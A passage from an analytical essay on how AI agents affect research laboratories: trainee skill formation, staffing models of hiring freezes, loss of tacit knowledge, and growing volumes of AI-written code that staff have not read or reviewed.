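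Other trials show that AI can improve learning. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints from a human tutor or no help with mathematics. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though the two hint groups did not differ significantly. In a trial described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. This reversed the roles in delegation, because the learners did the work and the AI judged it. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

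A tool that writes code for learners doesn't always harm their learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 learners aged 10 to 17 wrote Python over ten sessions, some of them with OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model. Codex improved its users' work during training by 1.67 standard deviations, but on a test without it, they did about as well as the other learners.

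Most of these trials are short. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, analysing millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. The study compares problems and settings in which AI use was easier or harder, rather than assigning students to use AI, so its conclusion depends on those comparisons being fair.

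None of this evidence comes from people training to be scientists, and these experiments don't test whether a trainee would notice an implausible result or choose a good control. Requarth, writing in The Transmitter, found no direct evidence about working scientists either, but trainees would be easier to study than established researchers. A laboratory could give AI agents to half of each intake from the first day and to the other half after six months, then ask everyone to find faults planted in an experiment.

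### Why a trainee may delegate anyway

A junior researcher may know that practice would benefit her later and still hand her work to an AI. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) explain this with a model of self-control. In each period, the researcher chooses between a short-term project, which yields a reward of 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long-term project, which yields a larger reward but only in the next period. An unskilled researcher succeeds with probability p_N without AI and with a higher probability, p_A, when the AI does the work. She becomes skilled by working without AI for one period, after which she always succeeds. If she delegates, she stays unskilled.

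Her payoff in a period is

u = r₁ − α(τ − r₁)² + δr₂,

where r₁ is what she expects her choice to pay now, r₂ is what it will pay next period, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next period. The largest immediate payoff she could get is τ. The middle term is the cost of resisting it, and α measures how hard she finds that. A long-term project pays nothing now, so working on it without AI costs her αp_N² in self-control when no AI is available and αp_A² when one is. With p_N = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, the cost rises from 0.25α to 0.64α, even if she never uses the AI.

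Suppose success in the long-term project is worth G = 2 after discounting. If she has no self-control problem (α = 0), delegating the project yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in every period. Doing it herself yields 1 in the first period and 2 in each later one, once she is skilled, so she learns if δ is above 0.6. With α = 0.5, delegating yields 1.28, while learning yields 0.68 at first and 1.5 later, so she learns only if δ is above about 0.73. If her δ is 0.7, she therefore learns when α = 0 and delegates when α = 0.5, although she is equally patient in both cases and knows exactly what the skill is worth. Without access to AI, she would have learned in either case.

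Fudenberg and Levine use "blowing off" to describe a new researcher who still takes on the ambitious project but learns nothing from it. If she finds temptation harder to resist, access to AI can lead her to drop long-term work for something quick. It can even lead her to do the quick project by hand, because having the AI available makes it harder to wait for a reward. That last result disappears if the effort of self-control is proportional to the temptation.

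AI can also raise skill acquisition in the model. For a sufficiently patient researcher, this happens when

Gp_N − αp_N² > 1 > Gp_A − αp_A².

The 1 in the middle is what a skilled researcher earns from short-term projects. Because she can always get that immediate payoff, she has to resist it whenever she works on something longer. The left half of the condition means that, without AI, a researcher prefers to stay unskilled and avoid this temptation. The right half means that, once AI is available, staying unskilled and delegating long-term work is worth less than being skilled.

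Both halves can hold only if G > 1/p_N + 1/p_A, which is 3.25 with the probabilities used above. If G = 4 and α = 3.7, remaining unskilled is worth about 1.08 without AI but at most 0.83 with it, so access to AI gives her a reason to learn. A laboratory would have little reason to rely on this effect, because she ends up with 1, less than the 1.08 she had without AI, and uses her new skill only on short-term projects.

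The model is purely theoretical, and Fudenberg and Levine do not estimate how strong the temptation is for real researchers. They also assume that skilled people do better without AI and conclude that such people never use it, but experienced researchers at the AI laboratories use agents constantly. They accept that if AI is most useful to experts, it can strengthen the incentive to become one. Their model treats all AI tools alike, so it cannot explain the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor.

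### Measures for trainees

Fudenberg and Levine suggest staged access, in which trainees get AI only after they have learned the basics. In their model, this works better than advising trainees to use AI sparingly, because the temptation comes from having the tool available at all. Staged access is hard to enforce, though. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check that people complied. An employer can more easily withhold its own agents, but a trainee may still have a chatbot on her phone.

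Requarth's graduate programme banned AI for thesis proposals and dissertations, although the faculty knew they could not enforce the ban. As he explains in The Transmitter, they wanted to signal that students should do this thinking themselves at least once. He would also protect first papers, first grant applications and qualifying exams from AI use, but he presents this as a cautious bet and has no evidence that it works.

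A milder rule would let trainees use AI only after an unaided first attempt. When an experiment fails, for example, the trainee would, before opening the agent, write down what she thinks went wrong and how she would check it. The Harvard experiment described earlier tested people's decisions while they had AI, so it does not show that answering first helps them learn.

Some AI tools already give hints or leave part of the work to the user. In Claude Code's Learning mode, the agent leaves small but important pieces of a program for the user to write, and ChatGPT's study mode asks guiding questions instead of giving direct answers. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has evaluated whether either mode closes the gap in understanding that Shen and Tamkin found. Even if they do, a trainee with a deadline can switch back to the normal mode.

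An AI could instead criticize the trainee's own work. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), students rated a practice session 1.29 points more useful for learning, on a seven-point scale, when AI feedback came with reflection on specific things they had said. AI feedback made almost no difference when they reflected on the session as a whole. These are the students' own ratings, which the Turkish experiment gives good reason to distrust.

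In an oral examination, a trainee explains to a senior colleague how her code works, why she chose a particular control and what result would have changed her mind. There is little evidence that this helps trainees acquire research skills. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2025 study in which interviewing introductory programming students about their code helped them learn, but introductory programming is very different from research training. An advantage of oral examinations is that they don't require a ban on AI, since a trainee can use it however she likes as long as she understands the result. However, they take up senior researchers' time, and the examiner must be able to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds fluent. A laboratory that wants to rely on oral examinations therefore has to start while it still has people who can conduct them.

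## How staffing cuts outlast the decision to make them

A laboratory relies on senior people it hired years earlier to examine its trainees. Managers can end a hiring freeze in an afternoon, but they cannot recover the years of experience that the people they did not hire would have gained.

A simple staffing model shows the delay. Next year's number of senior researchers is this year's number, less those who leave, plus the trainees who finish:

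N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 − a) + G(t+1).

Suppose a laboratory has 100 senior staff, 10% of whom leave each year, and hires 10 trainees a year, each of whom needs six years of training. Ten senior staff leave each year and ten trainees finish, so the number of senior staff stays at 100. The laboratory then hires no trainees for four years because AI agents can do their work, and afterwards goes back to hiring 10 a year.

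| End of year | Trainees | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the freeze) | 60 | 100 |
| 4 (freeze ends) | 20 | 100 |
| 6 | 20 | 100 |
| 8 | 40 | 81 |
| 10 | 60 | 66 |
| 17 | 60 | 84 |

The number of seniors doesn't change for six years, because people hired before the freeze are still finishing their training. Managers who review the policy at the end of year four find 100 seniors still in place and 40 fewer trainees on the payroll. The missing trainees would have finished in years seven to ten, and over those years the number of seniors falls to 100 × 0.9⁴, or about 66. By the end of year ten, the laboratory has been hiring normally for six years and has its usual 60 trainees again, so managers can't detect the shortage from current hiring.

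Recovery is slow because a normal intake adds only a few more people than a smaller staff normally loses. In year eleven, ten trainees finish and between six and seven seniors leave, a net gain of just over three. The shortfall in seniors shrinks by a tenth each year, so half of it remains almost seven years after the low point and almost seventeen years after the freeze began. The freeze saves 240 years of trainees' employment but loses 400 years of seniors' work, more than three quarters of it after year ten.

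The pace depends on the assumptions. With 20% attrition and 20 trainees a year, the same freeze leaves only 41 seniors by year ten, but half the gap closes in about three years. The model leaves out experienced hires from elsewhere, who could fill the gap at once if they were available.

A layoff is easier to notice than a hiring freeze. If the laboratory dismissed 34 senior staff, everyone would see the loss immediately, and managers who regretted it could ask some of them to return. After a freeze, managers have nobody to call back, because the people the laboratory needs either never entered the profession or learned it elsewhere.

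*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) uses the term "capability masking" for the mistake of treating AI output as proof that an organization has replaced the human capability behind it. The paper is a conceptual argument without new data. In the staffing model, managers could also be misled for six years even if they judged the AI perfectly, because the senior staff are still there.

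As long as the agents do good work, 66 seniors may be plenty. But if the laboratory wants to return to human work or human checking, being 34 short adds to both the exit cost and the restoration time.

### What the hiring data show

Nobody has yet published staffing records that follow researchers through such a cycle. The best data on junior hiring cover the US workforce as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

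Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has held up.

The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, hiring rates for young workers in exposed occupations diverged from those in the least exposed occupations. The rate at which young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell, by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations. In the staffing model, this corresponds to a smaller intake with no rise in attrition, the kind of cut that takes longest to show.

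Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. The update weakens that explanation. The gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

Remote work is a more serious rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in the junior share of new hires. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home (the rank correlation is 0.77). Each kind of exposure alone predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share by 2025. When both are included in one estimate, the effect of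 remote work remains, but the effect of AI is often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also fits remote work better. As Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out, the junior share began falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Accounting for remote work reduced the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 18 percentage points to 15. Both results could be right, because one team tracks how many young people have jobs up to mid-2026 and the other tracks who gets hired up to 2025.

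Accounting for education weakens the AI explanation more. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points. When they also control for remote work and interest rates, it is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. They note that the effect of education might itself be due to AI, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

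Other studies find little sign that AI has affected the job market for beginners. The economist Joshua Mask used the three years between the start of mass remote work and the arrival of chatbots to separate their effects. According to Temple University (2026), where he teaches, he found that entrants to occupations suited to remote work earn about 2% less, and that exposure to AI has no consistent negative effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. That is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to program but took a job in a shop counts as employed, even though she isn't learning to program at work.

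A laboratory that stops hiring juniors because they are hard to supervise remotely will run short of seniors on the same schedule as one that replaced them with agents. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler argue that better management can solve the difficulties of remote work, whereas a firm that can buy junior work more cheaply from an agent needs some other reason to hire juniors.

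### AI laboratories are hiring, but fewer beginners

The leading AI laboratories have mostly kept hiring researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them as still recruiting from "the same small pool" in the summer of 2026, with one prominent researcher leaving the start-up she had co-founded and reportedly returning to OpenAI within days. Meta did cut about 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, including some in its long-established research laboratory, but its stated reason was that smaller teams would make decisions faster, and it did not claim that AI had taken over the work.

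The clearest change is in who gets hired. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* describes a report on Anthropic's workforce by the company's own Anthropic Institute. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires, and from 21% of the technical departments in early 2025 to 14%. About a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic's total workforce and its number of technical hires both grew, but it must have hired fewer juniors than before unless its technical hiring at least tripled.

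The managers increasingly select for judgement and commitment, and care less about skills that agents now supply. Applicants with good judgement have usually acquired it in an earlier job, often by doing the tasks that agents now do. In the staffing model, the number of seniors eventually settles at G/a, so a laboratory that permanently trained a third as many people would end up with a third as many seniors, unless it could recruit people trained elsewhere.

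A rich laboratory can recruit senior researchers from other laboratories, but this doesn't increase the total number of them. Universities have trained many of these people, and The Information reports that AI laboratories are also hiring away computer science professors. If laboratories and universities both train fewer people, every employer will face the shortage at about the same time, and none can solve it by offering more money.

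Spending on agents could eventually compete with spending on staff. The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said at a conference in July 2026 that researchers would soon spend as much on Codex, the company's coding agent, as OpenAI spends on hiring them. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000, and the figure for the heaviest tenth of users is more than $1.75 million. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, and it has not said that it will hire fewer people as a result.

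Evidence of AI-related cuts at scientific institutes is thinner still. The large job losses at US government science agencies in 2025 came from the administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ask why an institution would keep paying researchers when it could buy computing time, but they pose this as a question for the future and do not report that any institution has made the switch. Their own experience suggests a reason to keep paying researchers. Their agents produced results in weeks that they estimate people would need months to review, so an institute that bought computing time and dismissed its reviewers would soon have many results that nobody had checked.

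### What leaves with people

When a researcher leaves, the laboratory loses her labour and her tacit knowledge, such as which instrument gives odd readings on humid days or why a colleague abandoned an obvious approach in 2023. An agent that reads every document the laboratory has will still lack this knowledge, because nobody wrote it down. In a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, experienced programmers working on their own software were 19% slower with AI, and Rohde notes that they complained the models didn't use undocumented knowledge about the code. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But the programmers could spot the models' mistakes because they knew things about the software that were not in the files.

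Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Employers seem to value people who have it. But an employer that hires no one to work beside these people still loses the knowledge when they retire.

Sometimes people stop sharing knowledge before anyone has left. At OpenAI, fewer researchers now take their problems to other teams' office hours, and the daily number of new questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help has also fallen. OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people where those questions are now being asked.

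When a researcher asks a colleague about a problem, the colleague learns what keeps breaking, and the researcher learns whom to ask about the next, harder problem. OpenAI has not reported whether its researchers now know less about one another's work.

Research on remote work suggests that casual contact matters. Lambert and Schindler cite a study in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback, and their code improved. Younger and newer engineers gained the most. An organization could bring back office hours within a week to revive the habit of asking questions, but that helps only if someone who can answer them still works there.

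### What rebuilding has cost

Industrial history gives some idea of how fast an organization loses expertise. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard studied the hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 airliner in the 1970s and early 1980s. The hours fell steeply at first as workers gained experience, but rose again after Lockheed cut production, which shows that an organization can lose what its workers have learned.

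Benkard treated experience as a stock that follows the same kind of equation as the seniors:

E(t+1) = δE(t) + q(t),

where E is the firm's experience, q is the number of aircraft it has just built and δ is the fraction of experience it keeps. His estimate implies that Lockheed lost about 39% of its experience each year. At that rate a firm that built nothing would have 61% left after one year and 37% after two. The figure combines individual forgetting with the departure of trained workers, so it cannot show how much either contributed. Building aircraft is also more repetitive than research. Still, the loss was much faster than the 10% attrition in the staffing model, and it happened at a firm that never stopped making the aircraft.

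The US nuclear weapons programme stopped making a material code-named Fogbank in the 1980s and later struggled to start again. Fogbank, whose composition is secret, is part of the W76 warhead, which the US Navy carries on submarine missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads, it found that it had kept few records of how to make the material and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2009 that the problem had caused $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year.

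According to an account Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 2009, records alone would not have been enough. Engineers reconstructed the old process, but the product was faulty. They eventually traced the fault to a modern cleaning step that removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The people who made the original material had not known the impurity was essential, so they could not have written that down or told their successors. The old factory worked because its staff kept doing the same thing with the same ingredients.

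A research laboratory may depend on similar accidental ingredients, such as an old data-cleaning script whose side effect makes a later method work. For a leading AI laboratory, $69 million would be a small sum, but a year's delay would be harder to bear, because one that has stopped trusting its agents cannot shorten the delay much by spending more.

### Firms that cut and then rehired

Most documented reversals of AI-related staffing cuts have been in customer service. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, stopped most hiring in 2023 and announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered and that it was recruiting people for customer service again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July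 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because of a new voice bot. The following month it reversed the decision, apologized and said the jobs had not been redundant. The staff's union said calls had been increasing and the bank had been offering overtime to handle them.

These two cases show that managers can overestimate what an AI system has replaced, even in work where customers complain quickly. They don't show how often staffing cuts fail, because a company that reverses its decision makes news, while one whose cuts worked has no reason to announce it.

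Both companies could also recover quickly. The bank reversed its decision before most of the affected people had left, and Klarna could hire and train new customer service staff in a short time. If customer service agents needed six years of training, Klarna would have begun to recover only in 2031. A research laboratory that made the same mistake would probably also take longer to discover it, because it would have no customers calling to complain about flawed experiments.

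### Keeping specialists and hiring steadily

A laboratory that wants to protect rare knowledge can pay a few specialists to stay. How many it needs depends on the risk that all of them leave. If only one person holds a piece of knowledge and has a 10% chance of leaving each year, the laboratory has a 65% chance of losing that knowledge within ten years. The chance falls to 28% with three such people and 12% with five. These figures assume that people leave independently, but rivals sometimes hire whole teams, so the true risk is higher.

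Fogbank suggests that the specialists also have to keep doing the work. Suppose five of the laboratory's 100 seniors always work without AI, and AI multiplies everyone else's output by four, as the median respondent in Anthropic's poll believed. The five then produce a quarter of what they otherwise would, and the laboratory loses 3.75% of its output. It could recover some of that by having the five train juniors and check the agents' work.

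Improving retention would preserve far fewer senior positions than continuing to hire trainees. If the laboratory in the staffing model cut attrition from 10% to 8% during years seven to ten, perhaps by raising pay, it would have 72 seniors at the low point instead of 66. If it kept hiring half the usual number of trainees during the freeze, it would have 83, but it would have to pay for them years before it saw any benefit.

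It can also try to catch up afterwards. If it hired 20 trainees a year for three years after the freeze, it would be back above 100 seniors by year thirteen. But seniors have to teach the trainees, and in year ten it would have 90 trainees and 66 seniors, compared with 60 and 100 before the freeze. If each trainee took up a fifth of a senior's time, the seniors' time left for other work would equal that of 48 full-time seniors, down from 88.

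Lambert and Schindler's model explains why a firm might not hire juniors even if it needs seniors later. The value to the firm of employing one more junior is

V_J = (ψF_S − w_J + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ_J).

Here ψF_S is what a junior adds to current output, net of the senior time she takes up, and w_J is her pay. She becomes a senior at rate λ per year, and V_S is what a senior is worth to the firm. Juniors leave at rate δ_J, and the discount rate is r. The denominator is always positive, so hiring her is profitable only if λV_S is larger than w_J − ψF_S, the amount the firm loses on her each year while she learns.

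Suppose a senior brings in $60,000 a year more than she is paid, the discount rate is 5%, and 10% of seniors leave each year. V_S is then 60,000 / (0.05 + 0.10), or $400,000. If training takes six years, λ is one sixth, so the firm can afford to lose about $67,000 a year on a junior. If rivals poach seniors and the leaving rate doubles to 20%, V_S drops to $240,000 and the firm can afford to lose only $40,000 a year on a junior.

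Lambert and Schindler use the model to study remote work, which can slow learning and make supervision harder. AI agents could change three terms in the same formula. They lower ψF_S when they do a junior's tasks more cheaply, and they lower λ if juniors who rely on them learn more slowly. They might also raise V_S by making seniors more productive, which would be a reason to train more seniors.

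The formula leaves out the option value of having seniors who can check or replace AI work, which is separate from the value of their ordinary output. If a junior costs the firm $80,000 a year and the affordable loss is $67,000, that option must be worth at least $13,000 a year per trainee to justify hiring her. The total for all 60 trainees is $780,000 a year, less than each of the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers consumes in computing at list prices. These amounts are illustrative, and a laboratory could substitute its own payroll figures before deciding on a hiring freeze.

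## Code and infrastructure that nobody on staff understands

A laboratory can keep all its senior researchers and still be unable to run its own software without AI if none of them knows how the software works. The computer scientist Peter Naur wrote the classic account of this kind of knowledge, "Programming as Theory Building" (1985). He held that a program exists in its builders' understanding, which he called their theory of the program. People who have this theory can explain how the program relates to its real-world job, justify the design of each part, and see how best to change the program when the job changes. Documents and code comments record only part of this theory.

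Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. One group had built it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the annotated code, notes on the design and personal advice from the builders, but it repeatedly proposed patches that ignored what the compiler's structure already made possible and would have ruined its simplicity. The builders spotted these problems at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without the builders' help, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it ineffective.

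Naur considered a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if the program still ran and gave useful results. He thought that documents alone could not revive it, and he advised a new team to throw the code away and solve the problem from scratch. In 1985, few organizations could afford to do that with a large program.

### Who understands an agent's code

Someone who asks an agent for a program usually knows what the program is for, which is one part of the theory, but possibly nobody knows the rest. When the agent starts a new session, it works from the code and any notes an earlier session left, so it is in roughly the same position as Naur's second group. The person who asked for the program knows even less if she never opened the files.

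Developers who use AI to write code can still read it. Michels and colleagues adopt a distinction that the programmer Simon Willison drew in 2025. A developer who has reviewed, tested and understood every line has used the model as a typing assistant, while one who checks the program only by running it is "vibe coding". In an extreme case, a developer named Steinberger described having about a hundred agents work on one codebase at once without stopping to read what they wrote.

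Statements by OpenAI's researchers suggest that staff there read less code as 2026 went on. In March, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki was letting AI write the code for experiments that had once taken him a week, but he would not let it design a whole system, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He still kept the theory of the design in his own head. Later that year, his colleague Daniel Selsam wrote in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models. Bodkin and colleagues quote his statement that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

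Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, had already said in January that AI wrote all his code, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #153*. He later wrote that staff had no choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what the first had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

Three researchers are too few to show how common this is at a large company, and Selsam was writing to warn the public about AI. But neither Selsam's remark about his own reading nor roon's remark about the staff's reading seems like advertising.

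The people who have to repair code are sometimes not the ones who asked for it. AI now lets anyone at OpenAI build applications that depend on the company's shared data systems, and the infrastructure team has to take over these applications when they fail. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," the team's leader, Tang, told the online publication Every. Her team therefore first sees many of these programs after they have broken. Anthropic quotes an employee who, on some days, sees everything break and doesn't understand why.

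### How fast unread code piles up

Comprehension debt is code or results on which an organization relies and which no one on its staff can explain unaided. For code, a rough measure is the number of lines produced minus the number of lines understood. Let U be the unread code, P the lines added each week and R the lines that staff read each week. Then

U(t+1) = U(t) + P − R.

Suppose a team of ten adds 40,000 lines of code a week with the help of agents, and each member spends eight hours a week reading it at 300 lines an hour. Together they read 24,000 lines, so unread code grows by 16,000 lines a week and reaches 832,000 after a year.

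The reading rate is cautious and based on a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco that the software company SmartBear published in 2006. Reviewers who read more than about 450 lines an hour found fewer faults than average in 87% of cases, and SmartBear recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour.

Ten people reading code 40 hours a week would get through 120,000 lines a week and clear the backlog in about seven weeks, or a little over ten if agents kept adding 40,000 lines a week. Both estimates are optimistic, because SmartBear also advised reviewers to stop after 60 to 90 minutes, when they start to miss more. But even at a third of the pace, they would finish in about five months with no new code arriving. A laboratory that needs six years to train a senior researcher can recover from unread code far sooner than from a hiring freeze.

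If output doubled to 80,000 lines a week and reading time stayed the same, the backlog of unread code would grow by 56,000 lines a week, three and a half times as fast as before. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that line counts overstate the gain in productivity, but whoever reviews the code still has to read every line.

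Departures also add to the backlog. In the example, each member reads about 125,000 lines a year. If no two people read the same code, one resignation returns 125,000 lines to the backlog, equal to nearly eight weeks of normal growth.

This arithmetic treats every line as equally important, ignores code that the team later deletes, and assumes that people understand what they read. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because Naur's second group had read everything and still didn't see how to extend the compiler.

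### Reasons that no person ever held

Reading code can establish what it does, but is much less reliable for finding out why someone chose one approach over another. Those reasons matter when a team wants to change the code and needs to know what will break.

Suppose an agent writes a script for training a model and picks twelve settings that nobody specified, such as how quickly to lower the learning rate or which documents to discard as duplicates. The model turns out well, and a year later a researcher wants to reuse the script with different data and asks which settings matter. A colleague who had written the script might remember that one setting fixed a crash and that another came from an old project. But perhaps no person ever knew why the agent chose its settings. An AI model can offer an explanation, but it may be a plausible guess based on the same code the researcher is reading.

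A researcher who inherits twelve unexplained training settings can still find out by experiment which ones matter. If each setting has one alternative, changing them one at a time takes twelve training runs. That would miss settings that matter only in combination, and testing every combination would take 2¹², or 4,096, runs. Those runs might take a weekend with a small model, but they are impractical with a model that takes weeks to train. The laboratory will then probably keep all twelve settings because nobody dares to change them. Nuclear engineers were in a similar position when they had to rediscover an impurity essential to Fogbank, a material used in warheads.

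People also write code without good reasons and forget the reasons they had. An organization that saves its agents' session logs might have a better record than one that relies on human memory, since an agent can write down why it made each choice with little extra effort. But the organization has to save the logs with the code they explain, and the reasons the model wrote down at the time may be incomplete or wrong.

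### What pull requests show

No AI laboratory publishes how much of its own code its staff understand. The closest substitute is an analysis of public projects that Bodkin and colleagues published in October 2026. It covers pull requests in 2,135 repositories (project folders with their full history of changes) from 224 organizations that develop AI. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer proposes and that colleagues can read and comment on before it becomes part of the project. The analysis compares pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from the nine months ending in June 2026.

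Bodkin and colleagues count a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. They also count the comments people left on particular lines. The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and its last two columns are calculated from their totals.

| Pull requests | Share reviewed | Comments per 1,000 lines | Lines per reviewed request | Comments per reviewed request |
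|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 77–78% | 3.96 | 366 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 79% | 1.82 | 603 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 71% | 1.44 | 772 | 1.11 |

People still review most pull requests, but comments per line have fallen by more than half. Among pull requests with no detected AI use, about two thirds of the decline comes from longer requests and one third from fewer comments on each. In June 2026, reviewers left just over one comment per request whether or not it showed signs of AI use, but the requests with signs of AI use were longer.

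The high-volume accounts look worse. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. But in projects that were active throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%, so much of the drop comes from projects that joined the data later. The accounts were grouped by volume alone, and nobody checked how much of their code AI had written.

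Whether AI-written changes get less review depends on how projects are weighted. Large projects dominate the figures in the table. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted projects by their number of regular contributors, the review rate in June 2026 was 78% both for changes with signs of AI and for those without.

The AI labels undercount AI code because they depend on traces, such as a signature the agent leaves in the record of a change, and many tools leave none. Bodkin and colleagues found such traces in 17% of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026 and treat this as a minimum. Some of the "no AI" requests therefore contain AI code, which may be one reason comments on them fell so much.

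A more basic weakness is that the number of comments doesn't measure how well reviewers understand the code. A reviewer can leave no comments after reading a change closely and finding nothing wrong, or can approve it without opening it. Comments would also fall if code improved or if automated reviewers caught the easy mistakes first, since the analysis counts only human comments. It also includes automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read. Bodkin and colleagues say that such measures can only show an auditor where to look. They give some reason to look by citing a 2014 study in which low participation in reviews predicted more faults after release.

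The same data suggest that reading every line is still feasible in ordinary projects. The median regular contributor submitted about 17,700 lines in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 6,300 in early 2024. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague could read that in four and a half hours a week, up from just over an hour and a half. The team in the earlier example produces three times as much per person. Laboratories whose staff direct dozens of agents may well produce more than that, but they don't publish comparable figures.

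### Whether the code is harder to maintain

Unread code would matter less if any competent programmer could take it over when necessary. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these versions at random and had to develop it further without AI.

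The second group worked about equally fast whether or not AI had helped to write the code they received, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. If anything, scores were slightly better when the second group had received code from people who used AI habitually. In the first phase, the median completion time was 30.7% shorter with an AI assistant.

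This is good evidence that code written with AI need not be messy. It is weaker evidence about comprehension debt, because everyone in the second phase was new to the code. The experiment compared newcomers to AI-assisted code with newcomers to human code, and neither group had the original developers' understanding of it. Outside the experiment, developers usually maintain their own code for a while, and when an agent writes the code, the organization loses an author who could have explained it. The study also took place in late 2024, when assistants mostly answered questions and completed code while a person stayed closely involved. Borg and colleagues say it largely predates agents that carry out whole tasks, and they name excessive code and the offloading of mental effort as risks to study in future research.

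In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor with an agent, with similar projects that had not. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 30%, and code complexity by about 41%. Both increases lasted and, the researchers estimate, contributed to the later slowdown.

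Teams chose whether to adopt Cursor, so matching their projects with similar ones cannot rule out other differences. A team might, for instance, adopt it at the start of a burst of new work and then slow down when the work is finished. Complexity also tends to grow with the amount of code. The two studies are still compatible, because one feature that a professional adds with AI may be readable even if hundreds of such additions together make the code hard to change, as with the patched compiler in Naur's example.

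Michels and colleagues propose that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature codebases, though none of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this. If they are right, a laboratory's results with agents will look better at first than later, and the difference will appear only after code has accumulated. Improving models could offset this. Many at Anthropic believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within a year. Staff would still have to read that code to understand it, although better code would be easier to read.

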